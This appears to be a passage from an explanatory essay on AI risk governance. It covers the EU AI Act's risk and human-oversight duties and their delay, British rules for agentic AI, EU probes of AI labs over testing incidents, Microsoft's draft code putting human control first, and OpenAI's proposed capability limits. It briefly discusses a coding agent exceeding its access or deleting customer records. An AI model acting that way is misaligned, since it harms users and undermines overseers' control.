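Critics also need evidence for their claims. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes severe disruption from outcomes that nobody could reverse, such as extinction or a permanent loss of human influence. It gives no probability for these irreversible outcomes. Critics who show that an AI could start a disaster still need separate arguments to show that it would spread, that intervention would fail or that recovery would be impossible. A critic who wants to stop an agent that could bankrupt its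 owner needs much less evidence than one who wants to stop all advanced AI because it could end civilisation.

Critics don't have to prove every step of a plausible route to harm before anyone acts. If the harm could be permanent and the developer cannot close the route, that is a good reason to pause. The developer is also usually better placed than its critics to investigate the route.

### What European law assumes

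The EU's AI Act puts much of the burden on providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Article 9 requires them to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout a system's life, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it.

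These duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amendment delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for high-risk uses listed in the Act. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is now August 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment changed little of substance and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

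Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers risks that a provider could reasonably foresee, so a risk that nobody could have foreseen falls outside it until somebody discovers it. Article 14 assumes that effective human oversight is possible. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act offers no evidence for this and leaves standards bodies to define meaningful oversight. An agent that edits a billing page is probably not high-risk under the Act, so its owner would have no duty under either article.

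*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar assumption in British rules on finance, data protection and online platforms. Regulators hold a firm responsible because they expect it to know the risks of its activities and be able to control them. With an AI agent, that knowledge is split between the developer, which knows the model's weaknesses but not how each customer will use it, and the customer, which may never learn of those weaknesses. Reed and colleagues would keep the customer primarily responsible but extend duties to the developer and to any firm that adapts the model before the customer uses it.

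The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's testing incidents. Bloomberg's sources expected the investigations to open in December 2026 or January 2027. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

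The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports. But the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers disagree about whether the rules apply to these incidents. This matters for other companies too, because developers often use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else does. If the exemption covers that use, outside checks on supervision may be weakest for the newest systems.

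### What AI companies propose

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. Under the code, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if the only way to succeed is to get around a rule. For the coding agent, this would mean leaving the billing page slow if speeding it up required access the agent did not have.

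The code describes how a model should behave, so it is no evidence that a model will behave that way. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. A safety case could cite the code as a specification, but the case would still need tests of whether models follow the code, and safeguards for when they don't.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting AI capability itself. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI companies would agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would change over time. This would put the burden of proof on developers before they build a more capable system, when stopping is still fairly easy. It would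 address the worry about less careful rivals only if those rivals joined.

Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

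Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. That training can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could build a far more capable agent while staying within the limit.

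Even a perfect measure of a system's ability would not show what the system can access. The two versions of the coding agent could use the same model and get the same score, even though one can only damage a test copy and the other can delete customers' records.
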